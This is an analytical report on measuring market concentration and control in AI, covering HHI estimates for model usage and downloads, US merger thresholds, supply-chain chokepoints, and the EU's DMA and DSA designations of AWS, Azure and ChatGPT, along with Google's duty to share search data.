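A download count has the opposite problem, because one download can serve many people or none. A hosting company may download a model once and answer millions of requests with it, while a badly configured test script downloads the same model every night. The data may also not be independent. Hugging Face counts most of the downloads, and *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) reports that Nvidia, which sells the chips that many of the models run on, has agreed to buy Hugging Face for 12.93 billion US dollars.

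Lambert, who runs a public dashboard of open-model adoption figures, calls all such measurements "incredibly imprecise" in *How big is the open model economy today?* (2026). Amazon and Microsoft probably run a large share of open models for customers, but Lambert has not seen either company break down usage by type of model. He relies mainly on three smaller hosting companies, Baseten, Fireworks and Together AI, whose businesses depend more directly on demand for open models.

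### How far the HHI moves

The best current figure for concentration measured by tokens comes from Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*. On 20 July 2026 the largest provider on OpenRouter had 19 per cent of usage, no other reached 16 per cent, and the HHI was 1,149. Akimitsu omits the squared shares of the smallest providers because OpenRouter pools them, so the true figure for the platform is slightly higher. The figure for the wider market is probably higher still, because people come to OpenRouter for a choice of models and its data exclude those who use ChatGPT directly.

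*The Open-Weight AI War* (2026), a blog post, quotes an analysis of downloads by Hugging Face from late 2025. Among models with more than a billion weights, Meta had 23.2 per cent of downloads, Alibaba 20, the French company Mistral 6.8 and DeepSeek 3.8. The squares of these four shares add up to 999. Another 15.6 per cent of downloads were of compressed versions of models, repackaged by people other than the original developers.

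Crediting repackaged copies to the original developers would raise the HHI from 999 to about 1,400 if the copies came from those developers in proportion to their own downloads, and to 1,966 if they were all copies of Meta's models. Hugging Face's figures do not support the second assumption, but an analyst who did not check them could place the market on either side of a legal threshold.

By October 2026, Alibaba's Qwen models apparently had half of all language-model downloads, and Meta's share had fallen from 30 per cent to 5, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Open Weights, Counted* (2026). Those two shares alone give an HHI of 2,525. The Stochastic Parrot is a machine-run news site, so someone needs to recount the downloads to confirm its result. The site also tracked a different set of models, so part of the rise since 2025 may not be real.

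| Measure | Date | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens on OpenRouter, by provider | July 2026 | 1,149 | 8.7 |
| Downloads of models above a billion weights, by developer | Late 2025 | At least 999 | At most 10 |
| Downloads of tracked language models, by developer | October 2026 | At least 2,525 | At most 4 |
| Frontier models released, by developer | 2025 | About 490 | About 20 |
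| Tokens on OpenRouter, by developer's country | July 2026 | About 5,450 | 1.8 |

Akimitsu took the count of frontier models from the research group Epoch AI. The count gives every model the same weight, regardless of how many people use it, so it produces by far the lowest figure.

The last row uses Akimitsu's finding that Chinese developers accounted for about 66 per cent of usage on OpenRouter and American developers for 33 per cent. His HHI by country, calculated from the models released, rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, but the 2026 figure is based on only 23 models. In 2025, the last complete year, China released 79 of 164 frontier models and the United States 68, which gives an HHI of about 4,040.

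A high concentration score by country matters because one government can pressure many developers at once. But the Chinese share on OpenRouter consists largely of open-weight models, so the Chinese government has less leverage over their current users than the US government has over users of closed American models.

### The US merger thresholds

The best-known lines on the HHI scale come from the merger guidelines of the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission. As Paul, Weiss' *DOJ and FTC Issue Final 2023 Merger Guidelines* explains, the agencies presume that a merger is illegal in either of two cases:

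- The HHI after the merger is above 1,800, and the merger raises it by more than 100.
- The merged firm has more than 30 per cent of the market, and the merger raises the HHI by more than 100.

The previous guidelines, from 2010, set the first test higher, at an HHI above 2,500 and a rise of more than 200 (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The 2023 version restored the threshold that applied from 1982 to 2010. The second Trump administration has kept it, according to The Global Legal Post.

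When firms with shares $a$ and $b$ merge, $(a+b)^2$ replaces $a^2 + b^2$ in the sum, so the HHI rises by $2ab$. Suppose the largest provider on OpenRouter, with 19 per cent, bought one with 15 per cent. The HHI would rise by 2 × 19 × 15 = 570, to about 1,720. The first test would not apply, because the HHI would still be under 1,800, but the second would, because the merged firm would hold 34 per cent.

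If Alibaba really held half of a market, buying even a rival with a 2 per cent share would trigger the presumption, because it would raise the HHI by 200 points. The same purchase would not have triggered it under the 2010 guidelines, which required a rise of more than 200.

According to National Law Review, the agencies presume that such a deal violates Section 7 of the Clayton Act, the main US merger statute, but the companies may rebut this with evidence. They might show, for example, that new competitors could enter quickly. The guidelines state the agencies' own policy and do not bind judges. In 2024 the Congressional Research Service considered it unclear whether courts would give market structure as much weight as the agencies did. The 30 per cent test goes back to a 1963 Supreme Court case, but the merger in that case raised the HHI by roughly 600, so the case is weak support for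 presuming harm from a rise of just over 100.

An HHI above 1,800 has no effect under these guidelines unless there is a merger. If Qwen won half of all downloads because developers liked it, Alibaba would not have broken any rule. US law prohibits monopolisation, but a case requires proof of both monopoly power and conduct that shuts out rivals, and an HHI doesn't prove either.

The thresholds are also of little use for assessing deals between companies at different levels of the supply chain. Nvidia and Hugging Face hardly compete, so the purchase would add almost nothing to the HHI in any market. Bologa reports that the Department of Justice is nevertheless asking whether the purchase could close off an important channel for distributing models. Hugging Face also appears too small for the deal to fall under European merger rules, which normally apply when at least two of the companies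 each have more than 250 million euros of turnover in the EU. Its annual revenue is only about 150 million dollars worldwide.

### Counting relationships between suppliers

Sales data are scarce, but Cen and colleagues offer an alternative by counting relationships between organisations. They began with 36 developers of large models and, for every month since November 2022, searched Google for news of each developer's partnerships, investments, acquisitions and similar deals. A language model then read the pages and recorded which organisations had supplied, funded, bought or worked with which others. The dataset covers more than 13,000 documents. When the researchers checked 50 randomly chosen relationships against the original pages, 45 were correct in every field, one had the wrong status, and they could not check the other four.

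The concentration measure includes only established ties between companies. A company's share is its fraction of all these ties. Multiple reports of the same kind of tie between the same two companies count only once per month.

| Part of the network | Companies | HHI (0 to 1) | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and hardware | 740 | 0.054 | 18.4 |
| Models | 1,204 | 0.036 | 27.6 |
| Data | 559 | 0.026 | 38.2 |
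| Investment | 2,020 | 0.012 | 83.1 |
| Whole network | 3,677 | 0.020 | 51.0 |

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which US agencies use, compute and hardware score 540 and models 360. These scores are not comparable with the agencies' 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market, because a chip order worth billions counts the same as a small pilot project. Cen and colleagues therefore expect weighting by revenue to give higher scores. The difference could be very large, since Nvidia's 83 per cent share of AI chip sales alone puts the HHI for that market at almost 6,900 or more, equivalent to fewer than 1.5 equal-sized firms. AI chips are a narrower market than compute and hardware as a whole, but they are the part that developers find hardest to replace.

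The method may also limit how high a concentration score can go. The definition suggests that each relationship counts towards the shares of both parties. If so, a company that took part in every relationship would hold only half of the total. A market with one supplier and thousands of customers would then score about 0.25, equivalent to four equal-sized firms, whereas an HHI based on sales would be 1.

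The starting list of developers also affects the result. Cen and colleagues observe that the effective number for models, 27.6, is below the 36 developers they started with, and take this as a sign of both concentration and good coverage. This inference is shaky because they searched for news about those 36 developers, so they were bound to find many relationships involving them. A longer list might well have produced a higher number. They also searched in English with San Francisco as the location, which probably makes Chinese suppliers look smaller than they are.

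The dataset is more useful for finding companies that many others depend on. Cen and colleagues sorted the network into clusters of organisations that share many partners, then counted each organisation's links to other clusters. In compute, Nvidia had 165 such links and the runner-up, AMD, had 48. In models, OpenAI had 213, Google 177 and Anthropic 168. If Nvidia stopped supplying chips, no other chip company would have comparable reach, whereas at least three model developers have reach comparable to one another's. These counts come closer to showing who could cut off whom, but they do not show how quickly a customer could replace a supplier.

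Cen and colleagues first had to decide which names to group together. They grouped DeepMind, Alphabet and Gemini under Google, for example. Choices like this can change the result. *The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts* (Liu, Ji and Lin, 2026) shows this for two cryptocurrency tokens, where one owner can hold many accounts. Merging accounts that public labels linked to the same operator raised the HHI for holdings of one token, Chainlink, from 135 to 562. It also raised the HHI for weekly transfers of Chainlink above 1,500 in one of thirteen weeks, crossing the threshold for a moderately concentrated market under the 2010 guidelines. The Gini coefficient of holdings stayed the same to four decimal places.

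### Chokepoints further up the chain

Akimitsu's paper covers much of the same supply chain but uses market shares, so its figures are on the same scale as the merger thresholds.

| Step | Largest holder | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% | 1,149 |
| Software for designing chips | Three firms with 74% together | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | About 57% | 4,174 |
| Advanced chip packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
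| Gallium production | China, 99% | 9,804 |
| Machines for printing the most advanced chips | ASML, 100% | 10,000 |

Concentration rises steeply from AI models to the materials and machines behind them. Akimitsu concludes that public debate has focused on models, the least concentrated layer. Competition authorities can do little about the other layers because foreign companies or states control them. Governments use export controls and industrial policy instead.

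The gradient is convincing, but its lower end is less certain than its upper end. The Dutch company ASML is undoubtedly the only maker of its type of lithography machine, while the figure for models comes from one platform, and Akimitsu himself labels it a proxy. The October download figures would rank models as more concentrated than chip-design software, but no company-level measure of models comes near the scores for packaging or lithography. Unlike the other rows, the gallium row treats China as a single holder, which makes sense when the government controls exports but would be wrong for a study of prices among Chinese producers.

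Akimitsu also explains why a high HHI can be dangerous even if prices stay low. Let $C$ be the cost of making a product, $p_i$ the price of one input, and $\theta_i$ the share of the cost that goes on that input. For small changes in price,

$$\frac{\partial \ln C}{\partial \ln p_i} = \theta_i$$

A 1 per cent rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by $\theta_i$ per cent. If gallium made up a thousandth of the cost of a chip, a 10 per cent rise in its price would add only 0.01 per cent to the chip's cost. A gallium monopolist could hardly affect the price of chips, but it could stop their production by refusing to sell. China began to require export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024.

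### Does a high HHI mean power?

There is a textbook reason to connect the HHI with market power. In a model that goes back to the French economist Augustin Cournot, firms sell identical products and each chooses how much to produce. Their average profit margin, weighted by market share, is then

$$\sum_i s_i \, \frac{p - c_i}{p} = \frac{\text{HHI}}{\varepsilon}$$

where $p$ is the price, $c_i$ is what it costs firm $i$ to produce one more unit, and $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly customers react to price. With an HHI of 0.25 and $\varepsilon$ equal to 2, the average margin is 12.5 per cent. Doubling the HHI doubles the margin.

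How concentration affects margins depends on how firms compete. If two companies sell identical products, have the same costs, can each serve every customer and keep undercutting each other, margins can fall to zero even at an HHI of 5,000. Which model of competition fits AI depends partly on how interchangeable the systems become. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) treats this as an open question and sketches one future in which AI models are as interchangeable as generic medicines and another in which a few very large companies keep a lasting lead.

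Many economists therefore object to inferring market power from concentration. Akimitsu summarises their objections, including Carl Shapiro's point that a market can become more concentrated because efficient firms win customers from less efficient ones. National figures also may not describe any actual market. One study that Akimitsu cites found that concentration in the United States rose nationally between 1990 and 2014 but fell locally, as would happen if large chains opened shops in each other's towns.

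Recent evidence on AI prices supports the objection. According to the OECD, the number of developers offering the best performance at a given price rose from two to eight in three years, and each typically kept its place for only a few months. The quality-adjusted price of language models fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026. Even so, the OECD calls the market highly oligopolistic. Prices can fall in a market with few sellers, at least while those sellers are still competing for the lead.

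However, control over price is only one kind of power. Users of Fable 5 lost access in June even though its price had not risen. A developer, or a government that can give it orders, may have great power over customers who have built their business on its model, even in a market with nine equal competitors. So the economists' objection also applies in reverse, and a low HHI does not mean that users are safe from this kind of power.

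The HHI is usually defended as a screen. It is easy to calculate and helps an agency with hundreds of mergers to review decide which to examine first, and companies can still rebut the presumption. Akimitsu adds that the index is informative when the market's boundary lies where substitution is hard. This supports his figures for lithography, because nobody can print the most advanced chips without ASML's machines, but it gives less support to any figure for models, because people disagree about where that market's boundary lies. The HHI is 1,149 for tokens and more than 2,500 for downloads, so the index alone cannot rule out concern about concentration. The cautious course is to calculate both and look more closely if either exceeds the threshold.

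Thomas argues that where nobody can calculate comprehensive shares, defining the market, measuring shares and assessing power become a single analysis of competition, based on effects instead of formal categories. He wants more empirical research, especially surveys. An analyst might ask a company's engineers which model they would use if their present one cost 5 per cent more, and which if it were unavailable for a month. The answers could differ, because a month-long shutdown would justify the work of switching but a modest price rise might not.

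The withdrawal of Fable 5 came close to a natural experiment, because customers had to use something else or go without. Gateways such as OpenRouter and Vercel could compare their customers' requests before, during and after the withdrawal. This would show what customers did, which they are not always good at predicting. If most switched to other closed models, that would support treating closed models as a separate market, while if many switched to open-weight models, that would favour a broader market. The comparison would be imperfect, since some customers may have waited for Fable to return and OpenAI had limited its own GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

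## User thresholds in EU law: ChatGPT, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure

The European Union can impose special duties on a technology company without calculating its market share. Under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a competition law for large digital companies, the European Commission designates a company as a gatekeeper if businesses depend on one of its services to reach customers, which it usually judges by counting users. The Digital Services Act (DSA), a separate law about harm to the public, also relies on a user count. In 2026 the Commission applied the DSA to ChatGPT, whose search users OpenAI had counted, and the DMA to the cloud businesses of Amazon and Microsoft, whose users are much harder to count.

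### The numerical test and the way round it

A gatekeeper must meet three conditions, and the Commission presumes that a company meets each one if it passes the threshold for it. Kirkwood's *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* (2026) and *Clouded Judgment* (2026), a brief from the International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), give the following thresholds.

| Condition | Threshold |
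|---|---|
| Significant impact on the EU's internal market | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one; operations in at least three member states |
| Important gateway for businesses to reach end users | At least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU |
| Entrenched and durable position | Both user numbers reached in each of the last three financial years |

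The test requires large numbers of both business users and end users, such as the sellers and shoppers on Amazon's shopping site. When both groups are large, many sellers probably need the site to reach their customers. The test applies only to services the Act lists as "core platform services", which include online search engines and cloud computing. A company that passes the test has two months to notify the Commission, which then has 45 working days to designate it.

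Gmail and Outlook.com both had enough users to meet the thresholds, but the Commission accepted that neither was an important gateway. Apple's iPadOS, the operating system for its tablets, had eleven times the required number of business users but slightly too few end users. The Commission designated it anyway in April 2024 after a market investigation.

The Commission can open such an investigation into any company that offers a core platform service but falls below the thresholds. It must then prove all three conditions with other evidence. The European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) lists the evidence it uses: a company's size and number of users, network effects (a service becoming more useful as more people join), economies of scale, lock-in, switching costs and the company's other businesses.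 Switching costs are the money, time and quality a user loses by moving to another system.

The Commission had rarely used this qualitative route. All but one of the 23 services under the DMA had met the numerical thresholds, according to *Cloud Hidden, Rationale Unknown* (2026) from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank. If Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services were added, three of 25 would fall below the thresholds.

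### Why cloud users are hard to count

Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure rent computing power, storage and software to other organisations. Suppose an airline runs its booking app on AWS and five million people use the app each month. The airline is Amazon's customer, but the travellers have no relationship with AWS, and ICLE explains that such people do not count as its end users. If AWS stopped serving the airline, none of them could book through the app.

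Adding up the audiences of every app on AWS would not solve the problem. Someone who books a flight, checks a bank balance and watches a film in one evening might use AWS three times and be counted three times. Removing the duplicates would require the airline, the bank and the film service to share their customer records. Even then, the total for any large cloud provider would probably be close to the EU's whole online population, so it would not help distinguish between providers.

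Individual cloud users are also hard to count because, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Kirkwood, most cloud business comes from enterprise contracts. One contract may cover a company with ten employees or a government department with 50,000. IE University (2026) reports that several participants in its discussion of the DMA and cloud computing raised the same problem, because a cloud provider's importance comes from how heavily large organisations depend on it. *Brussels vs. Brussels*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compares applying user thresholds to cloud services to judging a 100-metre sprint by how much the runner can bench-press.

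ICLE says that AWS and Azure also fall below the threshold of 10,000 business users. The Commission calls them gateways for "countless businesses", so the shortfall presumably comes from how the DMA defines a business user. An analyst who used the DMA's thresholds to measure control over AI would have the same problem with any company that sells models mainly to other companies.

### What replaced the count

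The Commission opened investigations into AWS and Azure on 18 November 2025. Its decisions to open them cited the two services' market shares and the risk that their integrated products would lock customers in, according to MLex's *Amazon, Microsoft decisions on cloud scrutiny published by EU* (2025). The Commission worked with the Dutch competition authority and consulted cloud customers, rival providers and software companies. It told Amazon and Microsoft on 25 June 2026 that it expected to designate them, and designated them on 8 December.

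According to the European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, AWS and Azure are the two largest cloud providers in the EU and have led the market for nearly two decades. The Commission found that businesses in fields such as travel, healthcare, finance and retail need them to deliver digital services to consumers. It also found that their size and range of services make customers dependent on them, that proprietary technical features make it difficult to leave, and that their large investments in AI reinforce their market position and this dependence.

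The case bears on control over frontier models because the Commission had said in June that AI tools and partnerships had become a decisive factor in customers' choice of cloud provider, and that AWS and Azure appeared to keep a large proportion of the new demand. A bank that keeps its records on Azure, for example, may find it easier to use an AI model there than to move them to another cloud. Microsoft would then gain from the bank's use of AI even if another company had built the model.

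The five findings contain only one figure, the duration of nearly two decades. The announcement omits what it costs a typical customer to leave AWS, how many have tried, and how difficult leaving must be before a provider counts as entrenched. Without a stated threshold, outsiders cannot predict how the qualitative test would apply to another provider, whereas anyone with the right data can check whether a service has 45 million users.

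### Is a large supplier a gateway?

ICLE's brief, published between the June findings and the December decisions, argues that the Commission confuses size with gatekeeping. An "important gateway" has to be both important and a gateway, and ICLE thinks evidence of revenue, capacity and investment can prove only importance. An airline uses AWS to make its product, much as it uses electricity, but travellers do not find the airline through AWS the way they might find a shop through a marketplace or an app through an app store.

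ICLE uses the electricity comparison to argue that the Commission's reasoning could apply too widely. If dependence were enough, any essential service that businesses buy on a large scale could count as a gateway, including payroll software and commercial property. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *EU's Cloud "Gatekeeper" Designation Is Another Overreach Under the DMA* (2026) makes the same objection, that businesses do not rely on cloud services to reach European consumers. ICLE acknowledges that Amazon makes nearly identical arguments.

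The Commission answers that businesses use AWS and Azure to deploy and run the digital services that consumers use. The Act gives this argument some support, because it lists cloud computing as a core platform service and its introductory text refers to services that can "affect" many end users, which does not require direct contact with them. ICLE accepts that this makes cloud services eligible. If a gateway always had to bring businesses and consumers together as a marketplace does, hardly any cloud service could qualify, and there would be little point in listing them.

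ICLE proposes a middle course: the Commission could designate a cloud provider if it showed that the market was likely to tip towards one or a few companies. This would limit the meaning of "gateway" more clearly than the Commission has in public. The test would also depend on much the same evidence as the condition about an entrenched position.

The difference between a gateway and an essential input matters less for measuring control than it does in court, because Amazon could stop the airline's app from working in either case. Kirkwood describes a global Microsoft outage from 12 to 14 November 2026 that affected government services, healthcare, schools and policing. The outage shows how many organisations depended on Microsoft, but not how many could have moved elsewhere with a few months' notice. Electricity suppliers can also stop their customers from operating, which is one reason many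 governments regulate them under separate laws.

The Chamber would prefer the Commission to use Article 102, the EU's ban on abusing a dominant position. But CSIS notes that AWS and Azure each have less than the 40 per cent market share that EU competition law associates with dominance. If so, Article 102 might not apply to either company, even when customers find it hard to leave.

### Can customers leave?

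ICLE also disputes that AWS and Azure are entrenched. AWS's worldwide share fell from about 32 per cent in 2021 to 28 per cent in early 2026. Prices adjusted for quality fell quickly between 2009 and 2016, and faster after 2014, when Microsoft and Google had grown large enough to compete. In 2024 AWS, Microsoft and Google abolished or sharply reduced the fees they charged departing customers to move their data. Demand for AI has helped Oracle and newer companies that specialise in computing for AI. In the first quarter of 2026 these specialists had about 5 per cent of a market worth 129 billion US dollars, or roughly 6.5 billion dollars.

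Many customers also use more than one cloud. In 2026, the software company Flexera surveyed 753 people who make decisions about cloud services. Of these, 83 per cent said their organisation ran work on AWS and 79 per cent said the same of Azure, so at least 62 per cent must have used both. However, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) and communications regulator Ofcom caution that such customers often put different work on each cloud. A company that runs its website on AWS and its payroll on Azure may not be able to move either quickly.

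Most of ICLE's evidence concerns competition for new work, while the Commission is more worried about customers who chose a provider years ago. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, said that customers should not be locked in with an old choice (Faisal, 2026, *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers*). Both can be right, because a provider may offer a new customer a large discount when it expects to keep that customer for a decade. ICLE mentions this pattern itself and treats the discounts as a sign that providers compete away the profits they later make from lock-in.

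ICLE replies that competition for new work also protects existing customers, because a provider that raised its prices would lose their next project. But ICLE also points to steep negotiated discounts, which weaken this argument, because a provider that negotiates separately with each customer can charge more to those who would find it hardest to leave. Lower fees for moving data also don't remove the proprietary features that the Commission identified. For example, an app written for one cloud's database may need rewriting before it runs on another's.

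Better evidence would come from customers who had moved. An analyst could record how long each move took, what it cost and how much software the customer had to rewrite, then compare customers of different sizes. The Commission consulted customers, so it may have collected similar data, but its announcement doesn't include any.

The CMA investigated the same two providers in Britain and concluded in July 2025 that each had significant and entrenched market power. Its inquiry group recommended a further investigation that could have led to special duties. In March 2026 the CMA's board instead accepted voluntary commitments on data-transfer fees and interoperability, which the CMA cannot enforce, and promised to review progress after six months. ICLE takes the board's decision as evidence that designation is disproportionate. But the decision is better evidence about which remedy to choose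 than about whether customers can leave, and the CMA's finding of entrenched market power supports the Commission on the latter.

### What the market shares can and cannot show

Kirkwood reports worldwide cloud shares of about 28 per cent for AWS, 21 per cent for Azure and 14 per cent for Google Cloud. ICLE traces these figures to Synergy Research Group's estimates for the first quarter of 2026. They are enough to put limits on the HHI. If thousands of tiny firms held the remaining 37 per cent, their squared shares would add almost nothing, and the HHI would be about

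$$28^2 + 21^2 + 14^2 = 784 + 441 + 196 = 1{,}421$$

The highest possible figure comes from giving the remaining 37 per cent to as few firms as possible. Google is third, so no other firm can have more than 14 per cent. The most concentrated split is therefore 14, 14 and 9:

$$1{,}421 + 14^2 + 14^2 + 9^2 = 1{,}894$$

The HHI is somewhere between the two, so these three shares are not enough to tell whether it exceeds the 1,800 line in the US merger guidelines. An analyst could rule out an HHI above 1,800 by confirming that the fourth-largest provider had 11 per cent or less. The most concentrated split of the remainder would then be 11, 11, 11 and 4, which gives exactly 1,800.

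Worldwide shares may also be the wrong ones to use. ICLE puts the combined share of AWS and Azure in the EU at more than 50 per cent, and Faisal reports Synergy's estimate that the three largest providers have about 70 per cent of the European market. If those figures describe the same market, its HHI is at least about 1,650. Ofcom estimated that AWS and Microsoft together had 70 to 80 per cent of the British market. Two firms with 70 per cent between them contribute at least 35² + 35² = 2,450 to the HHI, so the British HHI was well above 1,800 whatever the other firms' shares.

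The EU designated AWS and Azure but Britain did not, although Britain's market was clearly above the HHI threshold. Neither decision depended on the HHI. EU courts have confirmed that the Commission can designate a gatekeeper without defining a market or proving market power, so it avoids the disputes over market boundaries that make HHIs for AI models so uncertain. But it then needs another way to explain where it sets the threshold for designation.

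Microsoft's main public complaint was that the Commission had ignored Google Cloud's growing power (Foo, 2026, *Amazon and Microsoft ordered to comply with EU's Big Tech gatekeeper rules*). Faisal reports that Microsoft's spokesperson also mentioned Gemini, Google's AI model, and said the omission could distort competition. ICLE sees a risk that the Commission is replacing the Act's published thresholds with lower, unpublished ones.

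The Commission's finding that AWS and Azure are the two largest providers does not answer this complaint. If rank alone decided the matter, the third company in a market with shares of 28, 27 and 26 per cent would avoid designation for no good reason. The gap between Azure and Google is larger, with worldwide shares of 21 and 14 per cent, but no provision of the DMA makes a gap of that size decisive. The Commission could have a sound reason for treating them differently, such as stronger evidence of lock-in at Azure, and publishing that reason would help other companies and researchers.

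Amazon said it would challenge its designation in court. According to Faisal, it called the decision wrong on the facts and the law and warned that it could deter investment and slow access to cloud and AI services. Amazon had already argued in *Why applying the DMA to cloud would regulate away EU competitiveness* that falling prices and new investment showed a competitive market, and that the EU already had a law on switching between clouds. The judges may look closely at the Commission's reasons. When the EU's General Court annulled the designation of Facebook Marketplace, an online classified-ads service, it called the Commission's treatment of an important change in the facts "vague and hypothetical". The Commission will need firmer support than that for a prediction that AI will strengthen AWS and Azure.

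The Commission has not yet decided whether the DMA's duties suit cloud computing. Kirkwood explains that the Act requires gatekeepers to let users move their data continuously and switch between software services, with fines of up to 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, but that few of its provisions were written with cloud services in mind. The Commission is examining this question in a third investigation, also opened in November 2025. ICLE expects the report around May 2027, only a few weeks before AWS and Azure must comply, and reasonably calls this sequence backward. Open Markets Institute's *Levelling The Playing Field for Cloud Services*, which welcomed the June findings, argues that the two companies have used their position to lock in customers and extract money from European businesses and governments. If that is right, designation would help those customers only if the duties made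 it easier to leave.

### ChatGPT and the other 45 million

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA). The threshold for designation is 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. OpenAI had reported 159.1 million users of ChatGPT's search function, roughly three and a half times the threshold.

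Both laws use the figure of 45 million, but for different purposes. The DSA's threshold identifies services that reach so many people that their faults could harm the public. According to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026), OpenAI will have to assess and reduce risks to elections, public health, children and mental well-being, among others, and pay for independent audits. The Commission did not have to show that anybody depended on ChatGPT. The count of 159.1 million people would be the same even if all of them also used another search engine every day.

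| | ChatGPT under the DSA | AWS and Azure under the DMA |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Reach and public risk | Businesses' dependence on a gateway |
| User count | 159.1 million search users, against a threshold of 45 million | Below the thresholds |
| Other evidence | None needed to pass the threshold | Size, lock-in, long market leadership, AI investment |
| Duties begin | January 2027 | June 2027 |
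| Largest fine, as a share of worldwide turnover | 6% | 10% |

The count covers people who use ChatGPT to search the web, but not those who only talk to the model, draft letters with it or ask it to write code. Vermeulen and Lemoine describe search as a small part of how people experience the product. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, suggests, for example, that the DSA should apply when a user asks for the names of candidates in a local election, but may not when the user then discusses whom to vote for.

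The designation's scope is still uncertain. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the Commission does not appear to have separated ChatGPT's functions in its decision, and that OpenAI must also assess "related systems", which could include the chat function. Stan relies on Politico's reporting that most conversations would remain uncovered. The Commission will probably have to settle the question as it supervises OpenAI.

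The figure also depends on the product's design, because ChatGPT does not need to search the web to answer every question. If OpenAI made it search less often, the number of search users could fall while just as many people relied on the assistant. A measure of control over AI would need to count everyone who uses the assistant and how many of them have a good alternative. The DSA may help with part of this, because it allows approved researchers to request data from OpenAI for studies of risks to the public. That data might show how people use ChatGPT as well as how many do.

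### Could an AI assistant become a gatekeeper?

The Commission had apparently not designated any AI assistant under the DMA by early September 2026, when Vermeulen and Lemoine discussed designating ChatGPT only as a possibility. The December decisions concerned cloud computing. Generative AI is not on the Act's list of core platform services, and ICLE reports that the Commission concluded in its first review, in April 2026, that the Act needed no amendment. AI has also come up under the DMA as evidence in the cloud cases and in the Commission's work on Google's search engine and Android, which the Act already covered.

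ChatGPT could still qualify as a search engine, which is on the list. Vermeulen and Lemoine think a gatekeeper designation "no longer looks far-fetched", though the test would be stricter than the DSA's. ChatGPT's search function has far more than 45 million users in the EU, and investors value OpenAI at many times €75 billion. The three-year condition is harder to meet. OpenAI made the search function available to all users only in December 2024, so it is unlikely to have three full financial years above the threshold before the end of 2027.

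The Commission could open a market investigation into ChatGPT before it meets the user thresholds, as it did for AWS and Azure. The DMA also covers a company that will foreseeably gain an entrenched position in the near future. The Commission would need evidence that businesses depend on ChatGPT to reach customers, such as the share of a shop's visitors who arrive through it and how the shop's sales change when ChatGPT stops mentioning it.

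ICLE's main objection to the cloud designations would be much weaker if applied to ChatGPT. A few weeks before the DSA designation, OpenAI announced that companies would be able to advertise in ChatGPT across Europe. An airline that advertises there reaches travellers through ChatGPT in a way that it does not through AWS. So ChatGPT may fit the DMA's idea of a gateway better than the cloud services do, even though the Commission has designated only them under the DMA.

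## Google's search data: who qualifies for access and on what terms

Article 6(11) of the Digital Markets Act also requires gatekeepers that run a search engine to share some of their user data with rival search engines. Google is the only company with this duty. On 16 July 2026 the Commission specified which data Google must share, with whom and at what price, and issued a companion decision on Android. Under the search decision, AI chatbots that search the web also qualify for the data.

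### What a search engine learns from its users

Article 6(11) covers four kinds of data: what people searched for (query data), which results they saw (view data), where each result appeared on the page (ranking data), and what people did next, such as which link they opened and how soon they came back (click data).

PPC Land's *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (2026) explains why the Commission thinks these data help a rival. The rival can see which web pages its index lacks and which results satisfied people, including those who typed an ambiguous query such as "jaguar", which may mean the animal or the car. It can also better decide when to show a direct answer and which queries to suggest. If many people follow one query with a similar one without clicking in between, the second is probably a good suggestion.

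A chatbot needs the same information when it looks something up before answering, which is called grounding. The Commission found that Google's chatbots were better at grounding than ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's Vibe because of the data Google had collected from its search engine.

Google handles around 90 per cent of searches worldwide and Microsoft's Bing around 5 per cent. Google's advantage is greatest for rare searches. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*, reports figures from the US antitrust trial on the 3.7 million different phrases that people searched for on Google or Bing in one week. People searched for 93 per cent of them only on Google, 4 per cent only on Bing and about 3 per cent on both. The US court also found that Bing would need 17.5 years to gather as much data as Google collects in 13 months.

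### Why only one company took Google's first offer

Google began offering a European search dataset in March 2024. By the time of the 2026 decision, one company had taken a licence, and it had bought only a small sample. The public version of the decision omits the number of applicants.

Google released the data once a quarter, three months after the quarter ended, so the average search was 4.5 months old when a customer received it. Customers got only totals and averages, such as a result's average position over three months. A full quarter's data cost between €1.6 million and €9.9 million, depending on the customer's revenue. Google also excluded chatbots from access.

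The privacy filter did the most damage. Google released a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. Together with a smaller filter on results, this removed between 90 and 100 per cent of unique queries, but only 30 to 40 per cent of all searches. A small example shows how both figures can be true. Suppose 1,000 people each make one search:

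| Searches | Number | Google's 30-user rule | The Commission's rare-word rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "weather brussels" | 500 | Kept | Kept |
| "cheap flights rome" | 150 | Kept | Kept |
| Different one-off queries made of common words | 300 | Removed | Kept |
| Different one-off queries containing a rare word | 50 | Removed | Removed |

Google's rule keeps 65 per cent of the searches but only two of the 352 unique queries. A small rival has probably seen both many times already, and Google's dataset would not supply any of the other 350 that it lacks.

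Under the Commission's rule, a query passes if more than 50 signed-in users have searched for each word in it, even if nobody else has combined them. "Can rabbits eat courgette flowers" would pass. In the example, the rival gets 300 of the 350 queries it lacks. The Commission calculated that its rule would remove between 10 and 20 per cent of real unique queries.

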